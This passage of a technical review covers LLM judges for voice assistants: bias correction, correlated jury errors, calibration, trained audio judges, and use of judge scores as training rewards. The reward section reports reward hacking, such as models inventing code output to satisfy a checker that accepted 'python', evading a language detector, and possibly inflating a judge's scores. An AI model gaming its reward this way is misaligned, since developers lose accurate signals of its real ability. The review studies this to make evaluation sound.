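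The veto estimates the overall share of valid comments more accurately than it judges individual comments. Of 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, it would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly accept about 52, making about 94 errors in total. Because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, it would report that 93.5% of the comments were valid when the true figure is 92.5%.

The other method, regression, applies the pass-rate formula to every judge and system at once. With 14 judges and 14 systems, there are 196 observed pass rates. The 42 unknowns are the true pass rate of each system and the TPR and TNR of each judge. An algorithm searches for the values that best reproduce the observed pass rates while staying close to the human labels.

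The labels are essential because different combinations of unknowns can produce the same pass rates. For example, worse systems with more lenient judges can pass as often as better systems with stricter judges. With no labelled systems, the largest error was 15.8 points. One labelled system was enough to match the best voting method, and with five the error averaged 1.2 points.

Comparing that last figure with the veto's 2.8 points overstates regression's advantage, because 1.2 is the average error across six tests, each on the one system not used for calibration, while 2.8 is the worst error across six systems. The systems were also similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4% valid, so predicting each system's rate from the average of the other five, without using the judges, would give an average error of about 2.3 points. Regression roughly halves that error, but labelling five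 systems took about 200 hours. Regression also assumes that each judge's rates are the same for every system, and Fiedler's results show that this can be false.

### Why juries disappoint

A jury of judges should in theory be much more accurate than any one of them, because a majority can outvote individual mistakes. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a jury is really worth. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, the number is

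*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

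The jury was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. A jury of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other data sets, the best single judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence than they seem. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open models on preference comparisons and found that, even when all ten agreed, the models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

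Asking one model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) built juries from repeated answers by the same model on LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons. The error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

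That model does worse than a coin toss, so the benefit lost to correlated votes is easier to see with a better judge. If a judge is right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent votes would be right 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7 between votes, that would fall to about 81%, according to the statistical model that Yang and colleagues used. Their statistical model predicted the accuracy of the actual juries to within 2 points. Juries that mixed models from different families were also less accurate than independent votes would have been.

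Judges with very different designs can share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with *decision models*, which assign probabilities to a list of permitted answers and choose one without writing any reasoning. On the 84 errors that one decision model, Jev, made most confidently, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

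Some of these errors may come from debatable labels, since human raters had disagreed on most of the items that Jev got wrong in the data sets with several raters. Such disagreement can't explain the results on health advice, where doctors had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 items that Jev got wrong and the language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts. Most of the judges also tended to rate too low, so shared errors can make a jury too strict as well as too lenient. The median of the judges' ratings never significantly beat the best single judge, including on the human ratings of dialogue that Mehri and Eskenazi had collected for USR and FED.

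The minority veto can improve a jury even when its judges share errors, because it changes how many of them must agree to reject a response. But it can't supply information that the judges lack. Its *J* is 0.26, lower than the 0.37 of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

### Putting judges on the same scale

Judges that give ratings have a further problem, because one model's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Züfle and colleagues propose an *anchor set* of 32 conversations from CANDOR, the collection of conversations between strangers, for which the participants' own success scores are available. A developer runs a new judge on these conversations and adjusts its ratings so that their mean and spread match the human scores:

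new rating = human mean + (human SD / judge's SD) × (rating − judge's mean).

On a scale from 0 to 10, the human scores for the anchor set have a mean of 7.85 and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 0.94. Suppose a judge's ratings have a mean of 6 and an SD of 1.5. A conversation that it rates 7.5 is one SD above its mean, so the new rating is one SD above the human mean, or 7.85 + 0.94 = 8.79.

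The adjustment multiplies every rating by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so it can't change the order of the conversations. Phi-4-Multimodal's rank correlation with the participants' scores is 0.32 before and after. If a judge rates a conversation full of interruptions above a good one, the adjustment won't correct that.

The researchers chose the anchor set by trying 1,000 random subsets and keeping the one that worked best across their judges. They measured this by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is how far ratings would have to move on average to turn one distribution into another. On conversations outside the anchor set, matching the mean and spread reduced the average distance between judges' and people's ratings from 0.69 to 0.48. Matching the highest and lowest ratings instead increased it to 0.81.

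The same adjustment brought judges closer together on the calls about booking and changing flights, reducing the average distance between their ratings of overall success from 1.44 to 0.29. This shows that the judges now use similar scales, but their ratings could still be wrong, since giving every call a 7.85 would reduce the distance to zero. The judges' ratings still poorly matched human choices between these calls.

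Anchors are most useful when a company changes its judge. Matching the mean and spread could correct the drop in audio clarity ratings that Salesforce's researchers found when they switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro, if the anchor recordings resembled the company's calls.

### Correcting a single verdict

A corrected average is of very little use for assessing any particular exchange, because the Rogan–Gladen formula, prediction-powered inference and regression leave the individual verdicts unchanged. In the example with a true pass rate of 70%, the lenient judge accepts 897 of 1,000 exchanges, of which 672 are sound. An accepted exchange therefore has a 75% chance of being sound, compared with 70% before it was judged.

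A veto does change individual verdicts, as does giving the judge a reference answer or better input. Another option is a *cascade*, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with decision models as the first judge and inexpensive language models as the second. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The cascades often saved money, but the two kinds of judge made too many of the same errors for one to correct the other reliably.

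Human reviewers can correct individual verdicts, but they need to know which exchanges to check. Checking only the 103 rejected exchanges would recover 28 good ones but miss the 225 flawed ones the judge accepted. Reviewers who read accepted exchanges at random would find a flaw in about one in four. If they also read a random sample of the rejected exchanges, they could use the same labels to check whether the judge's TPR and TNR had changed.

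## Models trained specifically to judge spoken conversation

Training might enable a judge to detect interruptions, which no statistical correction can do. Chen and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, raising its accuracy from 7% to 98.5% on their synthetic exchanges and from 52.3% to 77.3% on real conversations between people and voice assistants. The result on real conversations matters more to anyone who wants to use such a judge, but it comes from only 44 recordings.

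### Three stages of training

The training data consists of 6,361 synthetic dialogues (about 146 hours), 100 recordings of people talking to each other, and 289 of people talking to voice assistants. A program assembled the synthetic dialogues from scripts, so it could log exactly when each speaker talked and which error the script contained. Human annotators labelled the real recordings.

In the first stage, the model learned to describe recordings without judging them. It had to list events such as interruptions and backchannels with their times, mark when each speaker was talking, or write a timestamped transcript.

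The second stage trained Qwen to give a verdict with reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 2,670 sample evaluations, each with an analysis of the content, an analysis of the timing and a score of 0 or 1. Qwen then learned to produce the same evaluations from the audio.

The third stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it what to write. For each recording, the model wrote four evaluations. Each earned half a point for following the required format and half a point for giving the correct score. The training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), then compares each evaluation with the rest of its group:

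advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose all four evaluations follow the format and three give the correct score. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Each correct evaluation has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73, so training makes evaluations like the correct ones more likely and those like the wrong one less likely. If all four receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that recording. The reward also doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so an evaluation that identifies the wrong moment as the problem still receives the full reward if its score is correct.

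### Why the teacher could explain flaws it had missed

As the teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from a text record with the start and end time of every utterance instead of the audio. With those times, finding the overlap in the flight-booking example takes one subtraction. This helps explain why the model could serve as the teacher even though it had judged a barge-in favorably when working from audio.

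The record also showed whether the overlap was a mistake, which is harder to determine. It listed the event as an inappropriate barge-in, and for dialogues with a planted flaw it could also include the error type. Gemini only had to explain a verdict that the script had already determined. The student could become a better judge than its teacher because it learned to connect the sound with labels from the scripts, while Gemini supplied the wording.

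In the blind comparison, human experts slightly preferred the student's explanations to those Gemini wrote after listening. The student's explanations averaged 4.13 out of 5 and won 55% of the time, while Gemini's averaged 3.95 and won 40%. With only 40 exchanges, the difference could be due to chance.

Part of the trained model's advantage may also come from having learned the labelling rules. It used the same prompt as the zero-shot judges, which doesn't say how long an overlap can last before it counts as a flaw. The trained model learned the limit from thousands of labelled examples, but the zero-shot judges had none. Chen and colleagues didn't test a zero-shot judge with the limits written into its prompt, which would have been a fairer comparison.

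### What each stage contributed

The researchers retrained the model without some of the stages or data. The table shows the accuracy of each version.

| Training | Synthetic (273) | Human–human (53) | Human–machine (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 98.5% | 86.8% | 77.3% |
| All three stages, no real recordings | 97.4% | 83.0% | 56.8% |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 76.6% | 84.9% | 72.7% |
| Stages 2 and 3 | 96.0% | 77.4% | 38.6% |
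| Stage 2 only | 65.0% | 45.3% | 63.6% |
| No training | 7.3% | 49.1% | 52.3% |

The first two training stages use only synthetic data but account for most of the improvement on real conversations. After these stages, the model was right on 32 of the 44 human–machine recordings. The third stage, reinforcement learning, reduced that to 25 when it used only synthetic data and raised it to 34 when it also used real recordings. The full third stage therefore added two correct judgments on human–machine recordings and one on human–human recordings, while raising the synthetic test score by 22 percentage points.

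Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy the most, leaving the model right on 17 of 44 recordings, no better than guessing. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning in the third stage left the audio encoder fixed. The encoder converts sound into input for the language model, so the model had to learn to detect overlaps and silences in an earlier stage. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether this version received real recordings in its third stage. If it didn't, the drop from 77.3% to 38.6% combines the effects of skipping the first stage and leaving out real recordings.

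That drop is too large to be due to chance, whichever recordings the two versions got wrong. The effect of leaving out real recordings is less certain. The full model was right on nine more recordings than the version without them. If it got every recording right that the weaker version did, then the recordings only one version got right split 9 to 0, which would happen by chance 0.4% of the time. But if each version was right on some that the other missed, the split could be as close as 19 to 10, which would happen by chance 14% of the time.

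### Near-perfect scores on synthetic speech

The trained model was also right on 96.1% of the second synthetic set, which draws on conversations that weren't in the training data. This shows that it can handle new topics, but it is only weak evidence that the model can handle new kinds of flaw or natural speech, because the researchers made both synthetic test sets in much the same way as the training data, with errors from the same short list.

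Data made this way can contain accidental clues. In the published examples, the dialogue with a barge-in has two turns and the smooth one has four. The assistant that wrongly gives up its turn says "Oh, sorry. Go ahead." A model could learn to reject short dialogues, or ones with that apology, and score well without using the timing. Nobody has shown that this model does so, but the ablations give some reason to suspect it. When reinforcement learning used only synthetic data, accuracy rose by 21 points on synthetic exchanges and fell by 16 points on human–machine recordings, which Chen and colleagues also interpret as overfitting to synthetic patterns.

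The human–machine result is better evidence, but its margin of error is about 12 points either way. The same three assistants appear in the training and test recordings, so the result doesn't show how the judge would perform on a different one.

On conversations between people, the trained model judged 46 of 53 recordings correctly, compared with 49 for GPT-4o. At most five of the recordings were flawed, and the trained model caught three of them while GPT-4o caught one. The trained model also wrongly rejected five to seven of the unflawed ones, so its true negative rate (TNR) was at least 60% and its true positive rate (TPR) was 86% to 90%. It would be the better choice for finding flaws despite its lower overall accuracy, although this comparison depends on a handful of recordings.

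### Judging tone and style

In *WavReward*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model for the narrower task of judging whether an assistant's reply suits the user in both words and voice. GPT-4 wrote three replies to each user's line, and speech synthesisers read them aloud. An irrelevant reply scored 1. A relevant reply in the wrong voice, such as an angry account of US history for a user who had asked for a happy one, scored 3. A reply with the right words and voice scored 5. Five experts checked and adjusted the resulting 30,000 exchanges.

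Ji and colleagues trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with partial credit for near misses:

reward = 10 × exp(−(*p* − *g*)² / 2σ²),

where *p* is the judge's score, *g* is the correct score and σ controls how quickly the credit falls. On 120 real conversations with two voice assistants, the trained judge gave the correct score 80.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the untrained model and 57.6% for GPT-4o-audio. With all-or-nothing credit it reached only 70.8%, and without written reasoning 59.1%. Training the model simply to imitate the correct scores gave at most 56.7%.

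These results differ from those of Chen and colleagues, whose judge got worse on human–machine recordings after reinforcement learning on synthetic data alone. The reason isn't clear, but the real conversations in the *WavReward* test may have been easier. Most replies from one assistant, LLaMA-Omni, were bad and most from the other, Kimi-Audio, were good, so a judge could do well by recognising LLaMA-Omni's voice.

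The judge also can't have learned anything about timing. Every synthetic exchange has exactly one second of silence between the user's turn and the reply, so the training data contains no interruptions, late replies or backchannels.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, trained a judge on pairs of dialogues. It gives each dialogue a number *r*, with no explanation, and the difference between the two numbers determines how likely the first is to be better:

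P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

In most of the 13,356 pairs, a recording of real people is labelled as better than a synthetic reading of the same words. In the rest, both versions of a dialogue use synthetic voices, and the more conversational version is labelled as better than the written-style one.

On the first kind of pair, the trained judge chose the real recording 96.6% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51.1% for GPT-4o Audio, both general-purpose models. On the second kind, training raised the model's accuracy from 49.2% to 97.2%, but Gemini scored 98.8% without that training, probably because the difference can be detected from the words.

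The labels record where each dialogue came from, but listeners don't always prefer the real one. In a random sample of 20 pairs, people agreed with the labels 76.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues report 83.5% overall, but that figure covers 75 pairs, many of which they selected based on the judge's confidence or because the judge got them wrong. The judge matches the labels more often than people do, so it must use some cues that don't affect listeners' preferences.

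Its scores also depend on the type of recording. Real conversations from YouTube score about 0.8, while the median for real studio recordings of scripted dialogue is −0.24. Synthetic speech from FireRedTTS-2, a system that wasn't in the training data, averaged 0.29. A developer who set the passing score at zero would reject most of the real scripted recordings and accept typical speech from FireRedTTS-2. The judge is useful for choosing between two versions of a dialogue, but not for deciding whether one dialogue is acceptable.

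### Learning timing from human conversation

A judge of timing can learn what people usually do in conversation and check whether an assistant does the same, so it doesn't need examples labelled good or bad. In *Talking Turns*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge on 2,000 telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection. It uses the audio encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper. Every 40 milliseconds, it takes the previous 30 seconds of sound and estimates the probability of each of five possible next events: the speaker continues, the speaker changes, the listener gives a backchannel, someone interrupts, or both are silent.

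The researchers judge an assistant by comparing its actions with these probabilities. When the assistant starts talking during a user's pause, the judge approves if a change of speaker was more likely than the user continuing. Interruptions are rare, so the rule for them is looser. The judge approves an interruption if the probability of interrupting is no more than 45 percentage points below the probability of the speaker continuing.

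Arora and colleagues tested the judge on conversations between people, treating what the speakers did as correct. The table shows how often the judge's decisions matched what the speakers did in the Switchboard conversations used to set the thresholds.

| Decision | Agreement when they did it | Agreement when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Start talking after a pause | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Give a backchannel | 71.6% | 74.8% |
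| Interrupt | 76.6% | 72.8% |
| Take over after interrupting | 61.3% | 57.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the judge is moderately good at the first three decisions and poor at the last. Perfect agreement isn't realistic, since speaking and waiting are often both acceptable. General-purpose models did much worse on a related test of predicting these events. Three open audio models from 2023 and 2024 were close to chance, and GPT-4o working from transcripts beat chance only on changes of speaker, where it scored 62.2% and the trained judge scored 78.6%.

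The researchers then applied the judge to about four hours of conversation between Moshi, a full-duplex assistant, and 11 people, mostly themselves and their colleagues. The judge approved only about a third of Moshi's interruptions. It was less useful when users interrupted Moshi. Moshi usually kept talking, and users took over after 17.4% of their interruptions, compared with 63.6% in telephone conversations between people. A simple count revealed this difference, but the judge's agreement with Moshi's decisions didn't differ significantly from its agreement with people's.

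*TurnNat*, which Zhang and colleagues tested on 1,000 pairs of natural and altered clips, goes further in replacing opinions with probabilities. Its model predicts whether each of two speakers will be talking in each of four periods within the next two seconds. This gives eight yes-or-no predictions and 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. The method assigns a penalty of −ln(probability), using the probability the model assigned to the pattern that actually occurred. A pattern with a probability of 20% has a penalty of 1.6, and one with 1% has a penalty of 4.6.

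The method averages the penalties over the two seconds before each point where someone starts or stops talking. The score for the whole conversation is

naturalness = −(½ × average penalty + ½ × average of the worst quarter).

Counting the worst quarter separately keeps an otherwise smooth conversation from hiding one bad interruption. The model learned from 250 hours of human conversation without quality labels.

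The best version scored the natural clip above its altered copy in 88.0% of pairs. It detected 95.0% of late replies and 92.5% of early ones, but only 81.0% of inserted extra turns. When it compared any natural clip with any altered one, it was right only about 68% of the time. Conversations probably differ in how predictable their timing is, so a lively natural conversation can score below a calm one with an added delay. Like the judge from Lu and colleagues, this method works much better for comparing two versions of one conversation than for accepting or rejecting a single one.

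People found the alterations less obvious. Three listeners judged each of 150 pairs, and the majority preferred the natural clip in 78.0% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues used these judgements to check the test clips but didn't compare them with the method's scores, so how closely the method agrees with people remains unknown.

Unusual timing isn't always bad. Shamsaie and Modarressi's intent-based scoring allows for this by using a separate human timing pattern for each kind of intent, but it requires people to label the speaker's intent.

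### What specialisation gains and costs

| Judge | Input | Training data | Output | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two-channel audio | 6,361 synthetic dialogues and 389 real recordings | Two analyses and a score of 0 or 1 | 77.3% on 44 human–machine recordings |
| Ji and colleagues | A user's line and one spoken reply | Most of 30,000 synthetic exchanges | Reasoning and a score from 1 to 5 | 80.8% on 120 real conversations |
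| Lu and colleagues | Audio and transcript, with alternating turns | 11,630 pairs of dialogues | One number | Not measured directly |
| Arora and colleagues | Both voices on one track | 2,000 telephone conversations | Probabilities of five events | 57% to 81%, depending on the decision |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two-channel audio | 250 hours of human conversation | One number | Not measured directly |

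The gains are largest where sound matters most, such as in detecting overlaps or distinguishing real speech from synthetic, but these models have narrower coverage. If an assistant plans the wrong city first after a user's correction, *TurnNat* can't detect the mistake because it uses only information about who is talking. The judge from Ji and colleagues might detect it, but none of its training would help it recognise a barge-in. Only the model from Chen and colleagues is meant to judge both words and timing, and its single score covers only the kinds of error in its taxonomy.

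That breadth also requires the most detailed labels. For the real recordings, annotators had to mark events and errors as well as overall quality, and the ablations suggest that the judge needs such recordings to perform well after reinforcement learning. Learning from ordinary human conversation requires much less labelling. The judge in *Talking Turns* needs only recordings with transcripts and times, and *TurnNat* can work without the transcripts. But developers still need labelled flaws to check whether these judges' scores agree with people's judgments.

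A trained judge may also be less reliable on voice systems it hasn't encountered. The judge from Lu and colleagues chose real speech over OpenAI's synthetic speech in 98.3% of pairs, but over FireRedTTS-2's in only 90.9%. *REAL* (2026) tests a judge trained to assess how lifelike synthetic speech sounds. The judge ranked four speech systems in the same order as people did, but its estimate of how often listeners preferred each system was 14.6 percentage points too low for Qwen3-TTS and 13.4 too high for OmniVoice. A developer could use this judge to choose the best of the four systems, but not to measure how much better that system is.

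Specialised models have mostly been compared with general-purpose judges from 2025 or earlier, and general-purpose judges are also improving. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Claude Opus 5 matched the majority of human experts on 89.3% of closed questions about full-duplex conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 85.0%. Pairs of experts agreed 77% to 88% of the time. This suggests that a specialised model is no longer necessary for checking things like whether a speaker kept to an assigned role. Both Claude models read only transcripts, so the result doesn't show that they can judge timing.

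## What happens when a judge's verdict becomes a training reward

A lenient judge's scores mislead the people who use them to evaluate a voice assistant. If developers also train the assistant on those scores, it can learn to give the kinds of flawed replies that the judge accepted, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

### From verdicts to a training signal

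Developers can train a dialogue model with GRPO, the method Chen and colleagues used to train their judge. The model being trained (the *policy*) produces several replies to the same conversation, and the judge gives each one a reward. A reply's advantage is again its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training encourages replies with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

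Suppose the policy produces eight replies, four sound and four flawed. A perfect judge gives each sound reply a 1 and each flawed one a 0. The mean and standard deviation of these rewards are both 0.5, so every sound reply has an advantage of +1 and every flawed one −1.

Now suppose the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 96% and a true negative rate (TNR) of 25%, like a typical judge of feedback on student code. The most common result is that it accepts all four sound replies and three of the four flawed ones. The mean reward is then 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.33. The rejected reply has an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven have +0.38. Training strongly discourages one flawed reply but encourages the other three exactly as much as the sound ones.

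The table shows how often each result occurs if the judge's errors are independent of one another.

| Judge's verdicts | Share of groups | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all eight | 27% | None |
| Rejects only one flawed reply | 36% | Encourages three flawed replies along with the sound ones |
| Rejects only one sound reply | 4% | Encourages all four flawed replies and discourages a sound one |
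| Rejects two or more | 33% | Depends on which ones |

When the judge accepts all eight replies in a group, the policy learns nothing from them. Averaged over all groups, a sound reply has an advantage of about +0.26 and a flawed one about −0.26. These advantages have the correct sign but are only about a quarter as large as they would be with a perfect judge.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

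That average assumes that the judge's errors are *random*, meaning that every flawed reply has the same chance of being accepted, whatever its flaw. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly for maths and code. It shows that if the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, random errors multiply the difference between sound and flawed replies by Youden's *J* (TPR + TNR − 1). In the example, *J* is 0.21, so the average advantages before division shrink from ±0.5 to ±0.105. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.

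Theory therefore predicts that a policy will learn more slowly when *J* is positive, make no progress when it is zero, and get worse when it is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that results from code-writing experiments broadly match this prediction, but that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at the same *J*. With *J* at 0.3, a policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

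Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed only 30% of rewards, even though *J* was still positive, so a positive *J* doesn't guarantee that a particular model will learn.

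Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the most optimistic case in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and rewarded it for the share of tests each program passed. They reversed every test result in a random share *p* of groups. Without these reversals, the model scored 0.890 on new problems. It lost less than one point when *p* was 20% or lower, and two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these losses, since the 95% interval for *p* = 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

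Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so if the correct advantage is *A*, the average advantage is

(1 − *p*)*A* − *pA* = (1 − 2*p*)*A*.

When the results of 20% of groups are reversed, the policy still receives 60% of the correct signal. Reversing the results of 10% of individual programs led to a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.883 when the researchers reversed 10% of whole groups.

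Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language model judges, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The policy started at 0.487 and peaked at 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters, and 0.704 with one of 4 billion. The larger judge therefore produced about 93% of the improvement that real tests did, and the smaller one about 53%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the smaller judge was clearly not "good enough". The researchers note that their random reversals don't represent a judge with a persistent blind spot.

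### Systematic errors can teach the wrong behaviour

An error is *systematic* if it depends on some feature of the reply. Suppose a judge accepts every barge-in but rejects every irrelevant reply. In a group with four sound replies, two barge-ins and two irrelevant replies, it accepts six and rejects two. The barge-ins have an advantage of +0.58, the same as the sound replies, and the irrelevant ones have −1.73. Because the judge makes the same mistake in every group, more training doesn't average it out. Once the policy stops giving irrelevant replies, the judge accepts everything, all advantages are zero, and the policy stops improving even though it still interrupts people.

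In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how systematic errors in the training reward affect models learning to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They planted the errors in an exact checker, so they always knew which answers were correct. They trained two models for 500 steps, then tested them on new sums. The table shows the share of correct answers.

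| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
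| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

With the "Certainly" error, the models learned to start their answers with that word but still worked through the sum. They improved for a while and then stopped, because the checker had begun to accept nearly everything. With the "python" error, they learned to write computer code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic, so their accuracy fell almost to zero.

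To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how good the answers containing a trigger were. Their measure, the trigger's *conditional advantage*, is the average advantage that an error-free checker would give those answers. They then trained OLMo many more times, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The table shows four of the results.

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
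|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A trigger did the most damage when it was already common and tended to occur in bad answers. The "reason step by" error initially affected only about one answer in eight, but it ruined the model, while accepting a random half of all wrong answers lowered the same model's score by only six points. A low false acceptance rate before training therefore does not guarantee safety.

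Another experiment supports this conclusion. The researchers changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. This version made fewer mistakes but trained worse models, probably because it pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

Systematic false rejections were less harmful. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual. A policy can often avoid whatever triggers a false rejection, whereas false acceptances reward it for producing the trigger. But if a judge rejects everything on some topic, the policy can learn nothing about that topic.

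These experiments used simple sums and artificial errors, such as a judge programmed to accept a keyword. Real judges also have blind spots, and policies can learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed when a yes-or-no judge supplied the rewards for maths problems. They caution that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

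The results don't contradict those of Plesner and colleagues, because the two teams studied different kinds of error. Acceptance bias in judges of conversation looks more like systematic error. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised a barge-in as a quick response, and the judges of student code tended to miss the same invalid comments. If the arithmetic results carry over to speech, a judge that consistently misses barge-ins would do the most harm to an assistant that already interrupts often.

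### Empty replies in speech training

Some of the clearest evidence from speech comes from *SteerDuplex* (Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues, 2026). They trained the full-duplex assistant Moshi to follow instructions about tone, persona and speed while handling interruptions. In side experiments, they used one kind of reward at a time and then examined 96 of the resulting model's replies.

| Reward used in training | Empty replies out of 96 | Score for full-duplex behaviour |
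|---|---|---|
| A judge's score for the words | 47 | 0.055 |
| A judge's score for the delivery, compared with a reference recording | 41 | 0 |
| Estimated sound quality | 41 | 0 |
| Promptness | 25 | 0 |
| A combination of these and other rewards | 4 | 0.371 |

The combined reward did much better on both measures, although 4 of the 96 replies were still empty. The study doesn't report how many replies were empty before this training or how the judges scored the empty ones, so the counts don't prove that the judges favored empty replies. The cause could also be that all the replies in some groups were empty and received the same score, in which case nothing in the reward would have pushed the policy to write something.

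Tyagi and colleagues combined several rewards to train the main model. Fixed rules scored the timing, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored the words from a transcript, but only in exchanges about taking turns and handling interruptions. Other rewards encouraged the assistant to keep talking for at least four seconds when the user hadn't asked for the turn. A separate check threw out silent or distorted recordings.

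The method also normalises each reward separately before adding them up:

advantage = Σ weight × (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

This prevents a reward with large values from outweighing the others. It also means a judge contributes nothing when it gives every reply in a group the same score. If the timing rules favour short, empty answers at that moment, a judge that accepts everything can't counteract them.

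The table compares the model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Responds correctly to an interruption | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Keeps talking through a user's backchannel | 71.4% | 80.6% |
| Barges in during a pause (lower is better) | 26.5% | 9% |
| Quality of replies after an interruption, out of 5 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
| Tasks where the user corrects something, out of 5 | 4.21 | 4.41 |
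| Everyday tasks, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.41 |

Timing improved substantially, but the average score over four types of task stayed at 4.17, which hides the drop on everyday tasks. In those tasks, the share of the assistant's utterances that ended while the other speaker was talking rose from 23.6% to 32.3%. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant now gives up its turn too easily in some situations.

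As training continued, the reward for handling interruptions rose from 0.45 to 0.79, but the assistant got worse at talking through a user's backchannels. It kept talking for 2.0 seconds after a backchannel, down from 3.2 seconds earlier in training and 2.6 seconds before reinforcement learning. A developer who watched only the interruption reward would have thought the assistant was still improving.

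Gemini 3.6 Flash supplied part of the reward and also helped evaluate the finished model, including in the first two rows of the table, so the policy could have learned to raise Gemini's scores without getting better. With a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores for replies after interruptions fell slightly, but the share of Audio MultiChallenge tasks completed rose from 13.6% to 14.4%. When both judges scored the same set of conversations, both sets of turn-taking scores fell slightly, although a broader comparison had shown a slight improvement. These small differences are therefore uncertain, and the published averages may be too high because they use the three best runs of each model.

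### How other speech studies use judges

A judge can also choose training examples instead of scoring replies during training. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) had a dialogue model write ten candidate replies at each point in a set of telephone conversations. A large text model, Qwen2.5-72B, rated them from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance. Replies that scored above one threshold became good examples, and those that scored below another or were very repetitive became bad ones. This produced 51,100 pairs of good and bad replies.

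The team then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the good reply in each pair more likely relative to the bad one. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −ln σ(β(Δ − Δ₀)).

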